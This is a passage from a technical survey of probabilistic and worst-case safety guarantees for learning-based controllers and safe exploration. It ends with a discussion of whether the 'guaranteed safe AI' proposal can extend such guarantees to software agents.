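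When a single bound on model error covers all states at once, the chance that it is wrong does not grow with the length of operation. Suppose tests establish, with 99.9% confidence, that the brakes deliver at least 6 m/s² of deceleration everywhere on the road. If they do, the worst-case proof covers every step of every drive, but otherwise the car may crash at any time. The total chance that the proof fails is 0.1%, whether the car drives for a minute or ten years, as long as the road and the brakes stay the same.

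*Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues, 2019) assumes that, with a stated probability, a single set contains the model error for all states, control inputs and times. The system also has random noise, which may be unbounded, so the paper limits the chance of a constraint violation only at each time step separately. If that limit is 1%, a run of 1,000 steps could have up to ten violations on average, and the chance of at least one could be as high as 100%.

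Treating a fixed but unknown quantity as if it varied randomly over time can make a machine look far safer than it is. Suppose a car's brakes deliver either 6 or 8 m/s² for the whole stop, with equal probability, and the car begins to brake at 20 m/s when it is 31 metres from a wall. It needs 33.3 metres to stop with the weaker brakes, so the chance of a crash is 50%. If a simulation instead picks the braking strength again every tenth of a second, the strong and weak intervals nearly cancel out, the car usually stops after about 28.6 metres, and the calculated chance of a crash falls below 1%.

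*Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2023) uses a learned model that works like this simulation. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights rather than fixed values, and the model draws new weights at every step, which is common practice. The paper calculates a lower bound on the probability that a policy reaches a target without entering an unsafe state. On the hardest test, policies designed to maximise this bound had an average guaranteed probability more than three times that of ordinary learned policies. Wicker and colleagues make clear that the bound is mathematically sound for the learned model, but it may not hold for a real machine, because the machine's physics does not change at every step.

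### Counting independent trials

The simplest way to estimate a probability is to count. If the car slides in 10 of 1,000 independent trials, the best estimate is 1%. An exact binomial calculation gives an upper limit of 2.4% with 99.9% confidence. At that limit, the risk of braking from $(4,3)$ is 4.7%, compared with 1.99% at the 1% estimate.

If the probability of sliding may differ between states, each combination of state and action needs its own interval. The grid has 80 combinations in which the car moves. For 99.9% confidence that all 80 intervals are correct, each interval can be allowed only one eightieth of the 0.1% chance of error. This raises the upper limit to about 3% for a combination with 10 slides in 1,000 trials. A planner can then let the opponent pick any probabilities within the intervals, and the result holds for all states at once. This approach needs 80,000 trials,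 but the designer can avoid most of them by assuming that the road is equally slippery everywhere.

The trials must also be independent. A thousand trials run on one dry afternoon share the same conditions, so they provide almost no information about rain.

Where a model has too many states to count transitions, a designer can count whole runs. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, record $N$ runs of a trained policy and fit a *barrier certificate*, a function that separates states where the policy behaves safely from the rest. If $k$ runs violate the safety rule and the function has $m$ adjustable parameters, the method bounds the violation probability with confidence $1-\delta$ by

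$$\epsilon = \frac{1}{N}\Big(k + m - 1 + \sqrt{2(k + m - 1)\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}}\Big).$$

For example, with 100 violations in 1,000 runs, 11 parameters and 99.9% confidence, the bound is 14.9%. The extra parameters raise it because a flexible function can fit the recorded runs by chance.

Prashant and Easwaran fit a strict certificate and a generous one, which give a lower and an upper bound. The policy's safety is least certain in the states between the two, so the method trains the policy further on runs likely to pass through them. A second neural network, which compresses camera images of the simulation into a few numbers, helps find similar states that the original runs missed. The experiments used 1,000 runs and 99.9% confidence.

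| Task | Bounds before further training | Bounds after | After the same amount of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (a four-legged walking robot) | 11% to 41% | 9% to 18% | 20% to 45% |
| CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 21% to 48% | 10% to 15% | 21% to 43% |

The gap between the bounds shrank greatly. Adding random noise to the simulated motion during the further training worked much worse, leaving bounds of 12% to 51% on both tasks. Even the best result allows a violation in roughly one run in seven. This bound applies to each run, so the risk accumulates over many runs.

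Counting runs also cannot prove that failures are extremely rare. A thousand runs without any failure support an upper limit of 0.7% on the failure probability, at 99.9% confidence. To support civil aviation's limit of $10^{-9}$, a designer would need about seven billion such runs.

### Gaussian processes and smoothness

A designer who assumes that similar states behave similarly needs much less data, because each measurement then says something about its surroundings. Gaussian processes, which Fisac and colleagues used to check their model in flight, make this assumption precise. For each combination $z$ of state and action, a Gaussian process gives an estimate $\mu(z)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(z)$, which is small near the measurements and grows away from them. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics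 Models*, rely on a known theorem that bounds the error for all $z$ at once. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|f(z) - \mu(z)| \le \kappa\,\sigma(z) \;\text{ for all } z, \qquad \kappa = B + 4\eta\sqrt{\tau + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)}.$$

Here $f$ is the true behaviour, $\eta$ measures the noise, $\tau$ measures how much could be learned about $f$ from the data, and $B$ limits how sharply $f$ can vary. With $B = 1$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\tau = 10$, a confidence of 99.9% gives $\kappa = 2.69$, and raising the confidence to 99.9999% increases $\kappa$ only to 2.99. However, the confidence depends on $B$, which the designer has to supply and cannot confirm from the data. For example, engineers might test the brakes every 50 metres and assume that grip changes slowly over hundreds of metres. If five metres of ice lie between two tests, the Gaussian process will predict good grip there with great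 confidence.

Goodall and Belardinelli use a Gaussian process in a filter that works like model predictive shielding, except that each prediction is an ellipsoid that should contain the real state with high probability. Every ellipsoid must avoid the fatal states, and the last one must lie in the safe end set. The designer has to supply both this set and the backup policy.

The resulting guarantee combines ignorance and chance. The model may be wrong with probability $\delta$, which counts once. If the model is right, each step $t$ still has a small risk $\epsilon_t$ from noise and disturbances, and these risks add up. For a machine that runs indefinitely, the paper suggests setting

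$$\epsilon_t = \frac{\epsilon}{\pi^2(t+1)^2},$$

which sums to less than $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 1\%$, the ellipsoids must extend 3.1 standard deviations at the first step and 6 at the thousandth, so a risk a million times smaller requires ellipsoids only about twice as wide.

Computing the ellipsoids takes much less time than simulating random outcomes. To show with 99% confidence that a step's risk is below 0.0001, a program would have to simulate about 46,000 escapes without a failure. In a runtime test that looked 100 steps ahead, computing the ellipsoids took 6.5 seconds, while simulating just 5,000 escapes took 116 seconds. Both methods are too slow for a controller that acts ten times a second.

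The calculation assumes that the predicted states follow a Gaussian distribution, even in its rarest outcomes. Goodall and Belardinelli tested this with 5,000 samples from the learned model at each step. In one obstacle task, 13 of 21 distributions failed a test for a Gaussian shape. The departures were small, but 5,000 samples are too few to check whether an outcome that should occur once in 10,000 cases is that rare. The filter also sizes its ellipsoids using the one-dimensional Gaussian distribution. If the state has four variables, an ellipsoid meant to contain 99.99% of outcomes contains only about 99.2%, so the true guarantee can be weaker than the stated one.

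The filter performed better in experiments than these reservations might suggest. Goodall and Belardinelli trained controllers five times on each of ten tasks, such as balancing a pole or steering around obstacles. At the end of training, none of the filtered controllers violated a safety limit, whereas controllers trained with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) still did so on eight of the tasks. Nine of the ten tasks had at most four state variables.

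The tenth was a simulated one-legged hopping robot with 11. The filter overrode the network at every step, so the backup policy alone controlled the robot, which still collected the reward for staying upright. The proven bound was also modest. A risk of 0.0001 per step adds up to 10% over 1,000 steps, which leaves a guaranteed safety probability of 90%.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* does not require smoothness or any particular distribution. It takes the errors that a model made in the past and uses one of the largest as the margin for the next prediction. With $t$ past errors and a permitted miss rate $\delta$, the margin is the $q$-th smallest error, where

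$$q = \lceil (t+1)(1-\delta) \rceil.$$

For example, with 99 past errors and a miss rate of 2%, the margin is the 98th smallest error. If the next error is no different in kind from the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the margin only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a 2% chance. For a miss rate of 0.1%, the method needs at least 999 past errors.

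"No different in kind" means that the errors are *exchangeable*, so their order carries no information. Errors from a moving machine usually aren't exchangeable. A car that is speeding up keeps entering states where its model may be worse, and its own actions determine which states it enters. *Adaptive* conformal prediction therefore widens the margin after a miss and otherwise narrows it slightly, so that the long-run share of misses approaches the target.

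*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to robots whose mass, friction and other properties change from run to run and are not given to the controller. The model predicts the next state as a weighted sum of pretrained neural networks, and quickly computes the weights that best fit the latest observations. The filter samples several actions from the policy, predicts where each would lead, and subtracts the conformal margin from the distance to the nearest obstacle. It then chooses among the actions that still look safe, or takes the least dangerous one if none does.

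The theorem limits the long-run share of steps that violate the safety rule to

$$\delta + \bar\epsilon\,(1-\delta),$$

where $\bar\epsilon$ is the share of steps at which the filter finds no safe action. Kwon and colleagues set $\delta$ to 2%. If a safe action is always available, up to 20 steps in 1,000 may violate the rule. If none is available at 5% of steps, the limit rises to 6.9%.

Such a limit makes sense for a robot that may briefly enter a forbidden zone, but it is of little use for a crash, because a car that has hit the wall can't keep driving to improve its average. The filter also typically looks only one or two steps ahead, so it can let the machine enter a lead-to-fatal state. The theorem accounts for this through $\bar\epsilon$ but places no limit on $\bar\epsilon$.

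Kwon and colleagues tested two simulated robots on four tasks each. At the end of training, the filtered policies violated the rule at between 0.5% and 2.65% of steps, depending on the task and on how many actions the filter sampled. Without the filter, the same learning algorithm had rates between 0.6% and 2.5%. On some tasks, whether the filter reduced or increased violations depended on the number of samples. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to large prediction errors, which can make the filter rank the actions wrongly.

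The next table lists what each proof limits, since the word "safe" covers all of these results.

| Work | What the proof limits | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | chance of ever entering a fatal state in a run | the designer knows the transition probabilities |
| Wabersich and colleagues | chance of a violation at each separate step | one set contains the model error everywhere |
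| Wicker and colleagues | chance, in the learned model, of missing the target or entering an unsafe state | the learned model describes the real system |
| Prashant and Easwaran | chance that a run violates the rule | later runs resemble the recorded ones |
| Goodall and Belardinelli | chance of any violation within a stated number of steps | smooth behaviour, nearly Gaussian predictions |
| Kwon and colleagues | long-run share of steps in violation | the margin stays calibrated |

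### When the machine meets conditions the data did not cover

Any of these bounds can fail under *distribution shift*, when the machine operates in conditions that differ from those in the data. If rain raises the car's chance of sliding from 1% to 5%, braking from $(4,3)$ crashes in 9.75% of cases, while the probabilistic filter still computes the risk as 1.99%.

A Gaussian process offers some protection when the machine enters unfamiliar states. Its standard deviation is large there, so the ellipsoids grow and the filter switches to the backup policy. It offers no protection when the dynamics change in familiar states. If a road freezes after engineers have measured it thoroughly, the standard deviation stays small even though the predictions are now wrong. The quadrotors of Fisac and colleagues faced a similar change when the team switched on the fan, and they stayed safe only because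 they kept comparing predictions with measurements.

Kwon and colleagues handle shift by re-estimating the model during each run and adjusting the margin to its latest errors. They trained with physical properties at 0.3 to 1.7 times their normal values, then tested at 0.15 to 0.3 and 1.7 to 2.5 times normal, with extra obstacles. Their full method, which also discourages risky actions during training, balanced reward and violations better than the comparison methods, even though most of those received the true physical values as an input. This is good evidence that the method adapts, but the proof still requires the margin to cover the model's error about as often as intended. Kwon and colleagues warn of "false confidence" if users trust the guarantee outside its assumptions, and recommend using the filter as one of several layers of protection.

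A margin that widens only after the first large error can also come too late. Suppose the car is 26 metres from the wall at 20 m/s when ice suddenly limits its braking to 3 m/s². The car can detect this within a tenth of a second, but it now needs 67 metres to stop.

Another response is to look for difficult conditions before the machine goes into service, as Prashant and Easwaran do when they train on states of uncertain safety. This can make the policy more robust, but their bound still assumes that later runs follow the same distribution as the recorded ones. A designer can relax this assumption by limiting how much the conditions may change. If at most 5% of runs take place in new conditions and the crash probability in the remaining runs is at most 1%, the overall crash probability is at most 5.95%, even if every run in new conditions ends in a crash. The recorded runs cannot establish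 the 5% figure, so the designer again depends on a bound from another source.

Fresh data from the new conditions would solve the problem, but the machine has to act while it collects them. Kwon and colleagues' filter applies no conformal margin during the first 100 steps of each run because it is still collecting the errors needed to calculate one. Goodall and Belardinelli's controllers violated their safety limits early in training, before the Gaussian process had enough data for its error bounds to hold.

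## Can a controller learn the model without entering a fatal state?

*Safe exploration* means collecting data about an unfamiliar machine without ever entering a fatal state. To do this, the controller needs some assumption about the actions it has not tried yet, because no amount of data is enough on its own.

### Why data cannot show that an untried action is safe

Suppose a car stands four cells from a wall and has never crept forward from there. The controller's data fits both a car that would move one cell and a car that would slide four cells and hit the wall. Because the data is the same, a learning method must make the same choice for both cars. If it ever tries the action, it crashes the second car, and if it never does, it gives up an action that is safe for the first. More data from elsewhere doesn't help, because both cars would produce the same data there.

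A controller cannot always refuse untried actions, because at the start every action is untried. Suppose it must choose between two actions, left and right, and nothing indicates which one is fatal. If it picks left with probability $p$, it crashes with probability $p$ when left is fatal and $1-p$ when right is fatal. At least one of these probabilities is 50% or more. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls a similar case the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever.

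Most of learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the learner can recover from any error, for example because someone resets it. Plaut and colleagues point out that some definitions of success only require the learner to do as well as possible from its current state. A car that has hit a wall meets that standard, because no action would improve its position.

### A safety function, or a way home

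Researchers have used at least six kinds of assumption to get round this argument. Hans and colleagues assume that the controller has a backup policy and a *safety function*, which rates how dangerous an action is. The controller tries an action only if the function rates it safe, and switches to the backup policy when it reaches an unfamiliar state.

They acknowledge that engineers can rarely write down a safety function in advance. For their simulated gas turbine, they fitted one to the data collected so far, to predict the lowest reward that would follow if the controller took a given action and then switched to the backup policy. The controller worked outwards in levels, trying every apparently safe action near the start before moving on. They ran two explorations, and neither reached a fatal state. One used a simple handwritten backup policy, which raised the fuel level up to 0.4 and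 lowered it above that. The other learned its backup policy from 324 recorded steps and explored less, because a weaker backup makes more actions look unsafe. Still, the data from either run was enough to train a policy that matched the best possible average reward.

However, a fitted safety function is itself a guess about untried actions. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that Hans and colleagues' method cannot prove safety because it relies on the best estimate of how the system behaves and ignores how uncertain that estimate is. More recent work keeps the backup policy but does not use a fitted safety function. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses several backup policies to compute a control-invariant set, and trains another to enlarge that set.

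Moldovan and Abbeel assign a prior probability to each way the system might behave. They require that if someone recalls the machine at a random time, it can return to its home state with at least a chosen probability. This limits the risk of entering fatal states, since a crashed helicopter cannot fly home, and of getting trapped, for example in a valley with no way out.

A rule that only requires every possible system to have a way home is too weak, because the ways may differ. If the road back runs through the upper valley on one map and the lower valley on another, and the controller cannot tell which map is right, it may take the wrong road. Planning with an average of the possible systems also fails. Suppose a door on the way home is either always locked or always open, with equal probability. In the averaged system, the door opens on half of all attempts, so the planner predicts that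 repeated attempts will eventually succeed. In reality, the controller has a 50% chance of being stuck permanently.

Deciding whether any policy satisfies the rule is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore enforce a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly, though this may rule out some safe plans. Their program explored simulated grids of up to 50 by 100 cells.

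### Smoothness and analogies

A controller can also assume that similar states are similarly safe. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) consider a setting where the effect of each action is known but the dangerous states are not. For example, a rover's controller can predict which cell a command will lead to, but not whether that cell is too steep. The rover must stay in cells whose safety value is above a threshold, and this value can change by at most $L$ per metre.

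Suppose the rover measures a value of 5, accurate to within 1, the threshold is 0 and $L$ is 2 per metre. The true value is at least 4, so every cell less than 2 metres away is safe. Before entering a new cell, the rover also checks that it could get back through cells it has already shown to be safe. It next visits the most uncertain of the cells whose measurement might enlarge the safe area. Turchetta and colleagues prove that with high probability the rover never enters an unsafe cell and eventually explores everything that any method could safely reach with the same measurement accuracy. The proof assumes that the starting point is safe, that $L$ is correct and that commands have no random effects.

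*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) allows actions to have random effects. Its example is the tightrope walker Philippe Petit, who could prepare for a walk between two towers by practising on a wire a few feet off the ground. The designer supplies an initial safe set and a list of *analogies*, each of which matches the outcomes of one action with those of another and bounds the total difference between their probabilities.

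The designer must also know a number $\tau$ such that every possible outcome has a probability of at least $\tau$. Without it, no number of trials could rule out a very rare fall. If $\tau$ is 5%, 135 trials without a particular outcome rule it out with 99.9% confidence, but if $\tau$ is 0.1%, it takes about 6,900. Analogies make it possible to rule out outcomes of actions that nobody has tried. If the probabilities on the two wires differ by less than $\tau$ in total, an outcome that is impossible on the low wire has a probability below $\tau$ on the high one, so it must be impossible there too.

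In return, Roderick and colleagues get an unusually strong guarantee. With a chosen probability, the controller never takes a dangerous action during training, however long training lasts, and it performs almost as well as the best safe policy at all but a limited number of steps.

### Warnings and mentors

Some controllers get outside help while they explore. The Delft controllers described earlier received a warning signal when danger was near, so Mannucci and colleagues did not need a safety function for the whole state space. Such a warning helps only if it comes early enough for the machine to escape.

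A *mentor* is a person or trusted program that the controller can ask what to do. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut et al., 2024) notes that a controller with a mentor still has to know when to ask. In its method, the controller asks when its present state is too far from every state in which it has seen the mentor act. This again assumes that nearby states call for similar actions.

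The measure of success is *regret*, the difference between the total reward the mentor would have collected from the same start and what the controller collected. Over a run of $T$ steps, both the regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than $T$, so the controller's average reward per step approaches the mentor's and its questions become rarer. Earlier results of this kind assumed a finite number of states, so that a controller could eventually ask about every one.

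This is weaker than hard avoidance. Suppose the mentor drives as well as anyone could. A controller that crashes early in a run loses reward for most of the $T$ steps, so slow-growing regret forces the probability of an early crash towards zero as $T$ increases. For any particular $T$, though, some risk remains. The bound also weakens quickly when states have many dimensions. With $n$ dimensions, regret may grow as fast as

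$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}.$$

Halving the average regret per step then takes a run 16 times as long for $n=1$, and 1,024 times as long for $n=4$.

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), a mentor explores in the learner's place and the learner learns from the results, so a safe but mediocre mentor can train a learner that outperforms it. According to the paper, if the mentor can reliably spot dangerous actions as they come up, it is better still to have the mentor veto only those actions.

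### Safe equilibrium exploration

None of this work on exploration had established how much of the safe set a controller can discover without taking a risk. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) answers this question for machines without random effects. The method starts from a sound model with transition sets $T(s,a)$ and also relies on a Lipschitz constant $L$ for the real machine. The constant here covers actions as well as states, so if two state-action pairs are a distance $r$ apart, their next states are at most $Lr$ apart.

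A *feasible zone* is a control-invariant set without fatal states, together with a list of the actions permitted in each state. The method, called SEE, repeats four steps:

1. Compute the largest feasible zone under the current model.
2. Try every action in that zone and record the result.
3. For each action tried, delete every predicted next state except the real one.
4. For the actions outside the zone, delete the next states that would violate the Lipschitz bound.

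It stops when neither the zone nor the model changes any more.

For the first step, Yang and colleagues use a version of the pruning backup with a discount factor $\gamma$:

$$G(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is fatal,} \\ \gamma \, \max_{s' \in T(s,a)} \min_{a'} G(s',a') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

$G$ is $\gamma^n$ if the worst outcome leads to a fatal state after $n$ steps, and 0 if the controller can avoid fatal states forever. Unlike the undiscounted backup, this equation has only one solution, and the calculation converges to it from any starting values.

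### A car that creeps towards the wall

Suppose a car is ten cells from the wall and can stay still or creep forward. The designer knows only that creeping moves it between 0 and 4 cells, though it actually always moves exactly one. The designer also assumes that the results of creeping from neighbouring cells differ by at most 2 cells, so $L = 2$.

In the first round, the car may creep from any cell at a distance of 5 or more, because even a slide of 4 cells would leave it at distance 1. It creeps from cell 10 to cell 4 and finds that it moves one cell every time. Since creeping from cell 5 led to cell 4, creeping from cell 4 must lead to a cell within 2 of cell 4, so at worst to cell 2. The method therefore deletes cells 1 and 0 as possible outcomes and adds creeping from cell 4 to the zone. It does not yet add creeping from cell 3, because the bound still allows that to end at cell 0.

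In the second round the car creeps from 4 to 3, which rules out a crash from 3. In the third it creeps from 3 to 2. Creeping from 2 might lead to 2, 1 or 0, and 0 is the wall. The method can't rule out 0, so the car stops at 2 for good, although creeping would in fact have taken it safely to 1.

### Why the model only tightens and the zone only grows

The model never becomes looser, because every step either removes possible next states or leaves them unchanged. It also stays sound, because the data never rule out the real next state, and neither does the Lipschitz bound if $L$ is at least as large as the true constant.

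As before, shrinking the transition sets never removes a safe state or a permitted action, so the zone can only grow. With finitely many states and actions, the process stops after finitely many rounds. Yang and colleagues call the result an *equilibrium*, in which the zone is the largest that the model permits and the model is as tight as data from the zone can make it.

They also prove that this kind of exploration cannot work without some form of continuity. Suppose the current zone is the largest possible, and new data tightens the model only for pairs inside it. Pairs outside the zone then have the same possible next states as before. If adding some of them were feasible now, it would have been feasible before, and the zone would not have been the largest. In the car example, without the bound, creeping from cells 5 to 10 reveals nothing about creeping from cell 4.

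### The link to cliques

The fourth step is harder than the example suggests, because outcomes that are compatible two at a time may not all be compatible together. Yang and colleagues draw a graph with one point for every possible transition (a state, an action and a next state). They join two points if the transitions belong to different state-action pairs and together obey the Lipschitz bound. A complete description of how the machine might behave has one transition for each of the $N$ state-action pairs, all compatible with one another. In the graph this is an *$N$-clique*, a set of $N$ points that are all joined to each other.

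The program can therefore delete any transition that belongs to no $N$-clique. Yang and colleagues call finding such transitions equivalent to deciding whether a graph contains a clique of a given size, which is NP-hard, but their argument does not show that graphs built from a Lipschitz bound include the hard cases. They know of no fast algorithm and use a simpler test. Their program deletes a transition if some other state-action pair has no remaining outcome compatible with it.

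The test never deletes a transition that it should keep, so safety is unaffected, but it may not delete every transition that it could, which can make the final zone smaller. Its worst-case running time is proportional to $N^3M^3$, where $N$ is the number of state-action pairs and $M$ is the largest number of possible next states, so doubling $N$ can multiply the time by eight.

### What the experiments found

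Yang and colleagues tested SEE on three simulated systems and compared the final zone with the largest one possible under the true dynamics. The *double integrator* is a point with a position and a speed, like the car on the grid except that it can move in both directions. The pendulum's angle and speed must stay within limits, and the *unicycle* drives at constant speed and must steer around an obstacle.

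| System | Change from the standard settings | Rounds | Share of the true zone found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | none ($L=1.73$, the true value) | 8 | 100% |
| Double integrator | $L=1.90$ | 10 | 100% |
| Double integrator | $L=2.00$ | 2 | 1.08% |
| Double integrator | no area where the model is exact | 1 | 0.04% |
| Pendulum | none ($L=3$) | 14 | 52.05% |
| Pendulum | larger area where the model is exact | 7 | 62.71% |
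| Pendulum | $L=4$ | 1 | 8.55% |
| Unicycle | none | 10 | 95.78% |

No run violated a constraint, as expected, because the initial models contained the true behaviour by construction and $L$ was never meaningfully too small. However, exploration can fail suddenly. For the double integrator, it found everything with $L$ at 1.90 but only about 1% with $L$ at 2.00. The first two systems also began with a small area around the resting point where the model was exact, and without it the double integrator barely explored. The unicycle needed no such area and began with the states farthest from the obstacle and pointing away from it.

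### Why the final zone can be too small, or too large

The final zone excludes a safe action if the data and the Lipschitz bound still permit a fatal outcome, as with creeping from cell 2. A larger $L$ makes this more common. With $L=3$, the creeping car would also never try cell 3, and with $L=4$ it would learn nothing beyond its first zone. With the true value, $L=1$, it would find every safe action after one round.

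The approximate deletion test can also keep the zone small. Yang and colleagues list this test and the Lipschitz bound as possible reasons for the pendulum's 52%, but they do not determine which was responsible. The zone may also remain small if the safe states form separate regions, because exploration will probably stay in the region where it began.

An $L$ that is too small is much worse, because the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose cell 3 is icy, so that creeping from there slides the car three cells into the wall. Creeping from 4 leads to 3 and creeping from 3 leads to 0, so the true constant is 3. The designer's original model allowed for this crash because it included slides of up to 4 cells. But with $L=2$, the method rules out the crash after the car has crept from 4 to 3. The car then creeps again and hits the wall.

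The designer could not have foreseen this from the data. Yang and colleagues recommend starting with a large $L$ and lowering it until the zone becomes useful, but never below the true value. They suggest estimating the true value from the steepest changes in recorded data. For the creeping car, every recorded pair of neighbouring results differs by one cell, so the estimate would be 1. The ice lies outside the area the car has explored, and the impossibility argument applies to it as to any untried action. The designer therefore has to set $L$ from knowledge of the machine and its surroundings, such as a limit on how much grip can change from one cell to the next.

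The method also assumes that one trial shows what an action will always do. If an action's effects are random, step 3 could delete rare outcomes.

### Accepting a few failures

SEE requires too much computation for machines with many state variables. Dyna-SAuR, by Eisele and colleagues, uses a similar loop with neural networks, but without the proof. It trains seven networks on the same data to predict the next state, and the model counts as certain where their predictions agree closely enough. A safety filter then learns entirely in simulation, using this model. The filter earns 1 point for every step and loses 100 if the machine fails or enters an uncertain region. The control policy collects new data with the filter in place, which expands the certain region, so a new filter can allow more actions.

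The method was tested on a cart that must carry an upright pole to a point near the end of its track, and on a two-legged walking robot with 17 state variables, with ten training runs for each. On the cart, it failed at most once per run. On both tasks, it had at least 100 times fewer failures than the three methods it was compared with. Among the safe methods, it performed best on the cart and about as well as the strongest on the walker. A method with no safety mechanism earned more reward than all the safe methods.

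These counts exclude the method's initial data, which was 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for the walker. Eisele and colleagues collected it without safety constraints, using a stabilising controller with added noise and replacing every second action with a random one. On a real machine, collecting this data would be the dangerous part, unless records from normal operation could replace it.

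Agreement between networks is also weaker evidence than a sound model provides. In a check of the first five cart models, every prediction tested in the region classed as certain had an error below 0.01, which is reassuring for a system as smooth as a cart and pole. But seven networks trained on dry road may all predict good grip on an icy patch if their training data included no ice.

### Learning a safe set from records

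A controller can avoid exploring altogether if it learns from existing data. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents a method, MoViL, that in effect prunes a graph using only recorded transitions. MoViL starts with all non-fatal states and removes some in each round. A recorded transition counts as good if it caused no violation and ended in a state that was kept in the previous round. A neural network estimates what share of the recorded actions in each state were good, and MoViL keeps the state if the estimate is at least 10%. It always keeps states from which the data contain a long enough safe run.

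Exact pruning would keep any state with at least one safe action. The 10% threshold makes the result less sensitive to errors in the network, but it can discard a state from which only a rare, precise manoeuvre leads to safety.

Wang and Zhang prove that if the machine has no random effects and the network never overestimates the share by 10 percentage points or more, every state that survives $k$ rounds can stay safe for $k$ steps. The limit on overestimation must hold for every state that survived the previous round, including states that don't appear in the records, where the data don't limit the network's error.

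They compared the result with an accurate grid calculation for a simulated car steering around an obstacle. Of the two other methods, FVI uses the true dynamics, while FISOR learned from the same 200,000 recorded transitions as MoViL.

| Method | Unsafe states classed as safe | Safe states classed as unsafe | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
| FVI | 0.21% | 0.91% | 50 min |
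| FISOR | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |

MoViL's set overlapped most with the correct one, at 99.34%. But the first column matters most for hard avoidance, and FISOR did better there by being more cautious.

Wang and Zhang also tested MoViL on 17 simulated driving and robot tasks with a cost limit of 10 per run. It met the limit on all of them, with an average cost below 0.5, the lowest of the seven methods compared. Because these are averages and the cost on the driving tasks includes collisions, some runs may still have ended in a crash. When the learned check rejects an action, the controller picks whichever of ten candidates has the lowest predicted cost, even if that action also fails the check.

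The records for the car and the obstacle came from simulated runs with random or full steering. Many of these runs began close to the obstacle, and a real car driven that way would have hit it.

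## Can AI agents that act through software be given such guarantees?

Some AI systems act through software instead of motors. In such an *agent*, a language model receives a goal in plain language, issues a command such as "delete this file" or "send this payment", reads the result and chooses the next command. Some of these commands are as irreversible as a crash. The method used for the car still applies in principle, so the designer would mark the fatal states and remove every action after which a fatal state can no longer be ruled out. But this requires a model, a list of fatal states and an operating envelope that cover computers, companies and people.

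### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that high-risk AI systems should come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which they argue testing cannot provide. For example, testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. The proposed guarantee has three parts, each with a counterpart in control.

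| Part | Counterpart in control | For an agent that manages files |
|---|---|---|
| World model | model with transition sets | what each command can do to the files |
| Safety specification | fatal function | "the production database is gone" counts as fatal |
| Verifier | pruning, or a proof | a check that no permitted series of commands deletes the database |

The world model must cover every future effect of the AI that matters to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate those effects. This is the soundness condition from earlier sections. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy proved safe for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. These errors add up over a long task, like the small risks per step in an earlier section.

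A model trained on data is the easiest kind to obtain, but Dalrymple and colleagues rank an opaque trained simulator only one level above having no world model at all. Yu (2026) points out in *Towards Safe World Models* that accurate predictions are not enough, because errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models whose error can be measured and which a program can verify, but this is still a research agenda, not a working system.

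### Modelling people

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules, and that nobody could collect enough data about the starting conditions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the model matches reality.

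Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be sound without being exact. For example, a model that only bounds a temperature below 50 is enough if the proof needs nothing more precise. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people similarly, by listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and checking the specification against all of them.

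This could work for a pedestrian, who can move only a limited distance in a second, but it works badly for someone who reads an agent's emails. A sound set of reactions would have to include misreading the message, acting on it rashly and forwarding it to a stranger. If any of these could cause serious harm, the verifier would have to forbid the email, just as pruning kept the car parked when its brakes might fail at every step. Ammann accepts much of this objection, and considers the approach less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do and not promising for chatbots.

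Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI that could carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This argument is weaker than it looks because a plan has to work along only one path, and the AI can correct it along the way, while a safety proof has to cover every path in advance.

### Defining the fatal states

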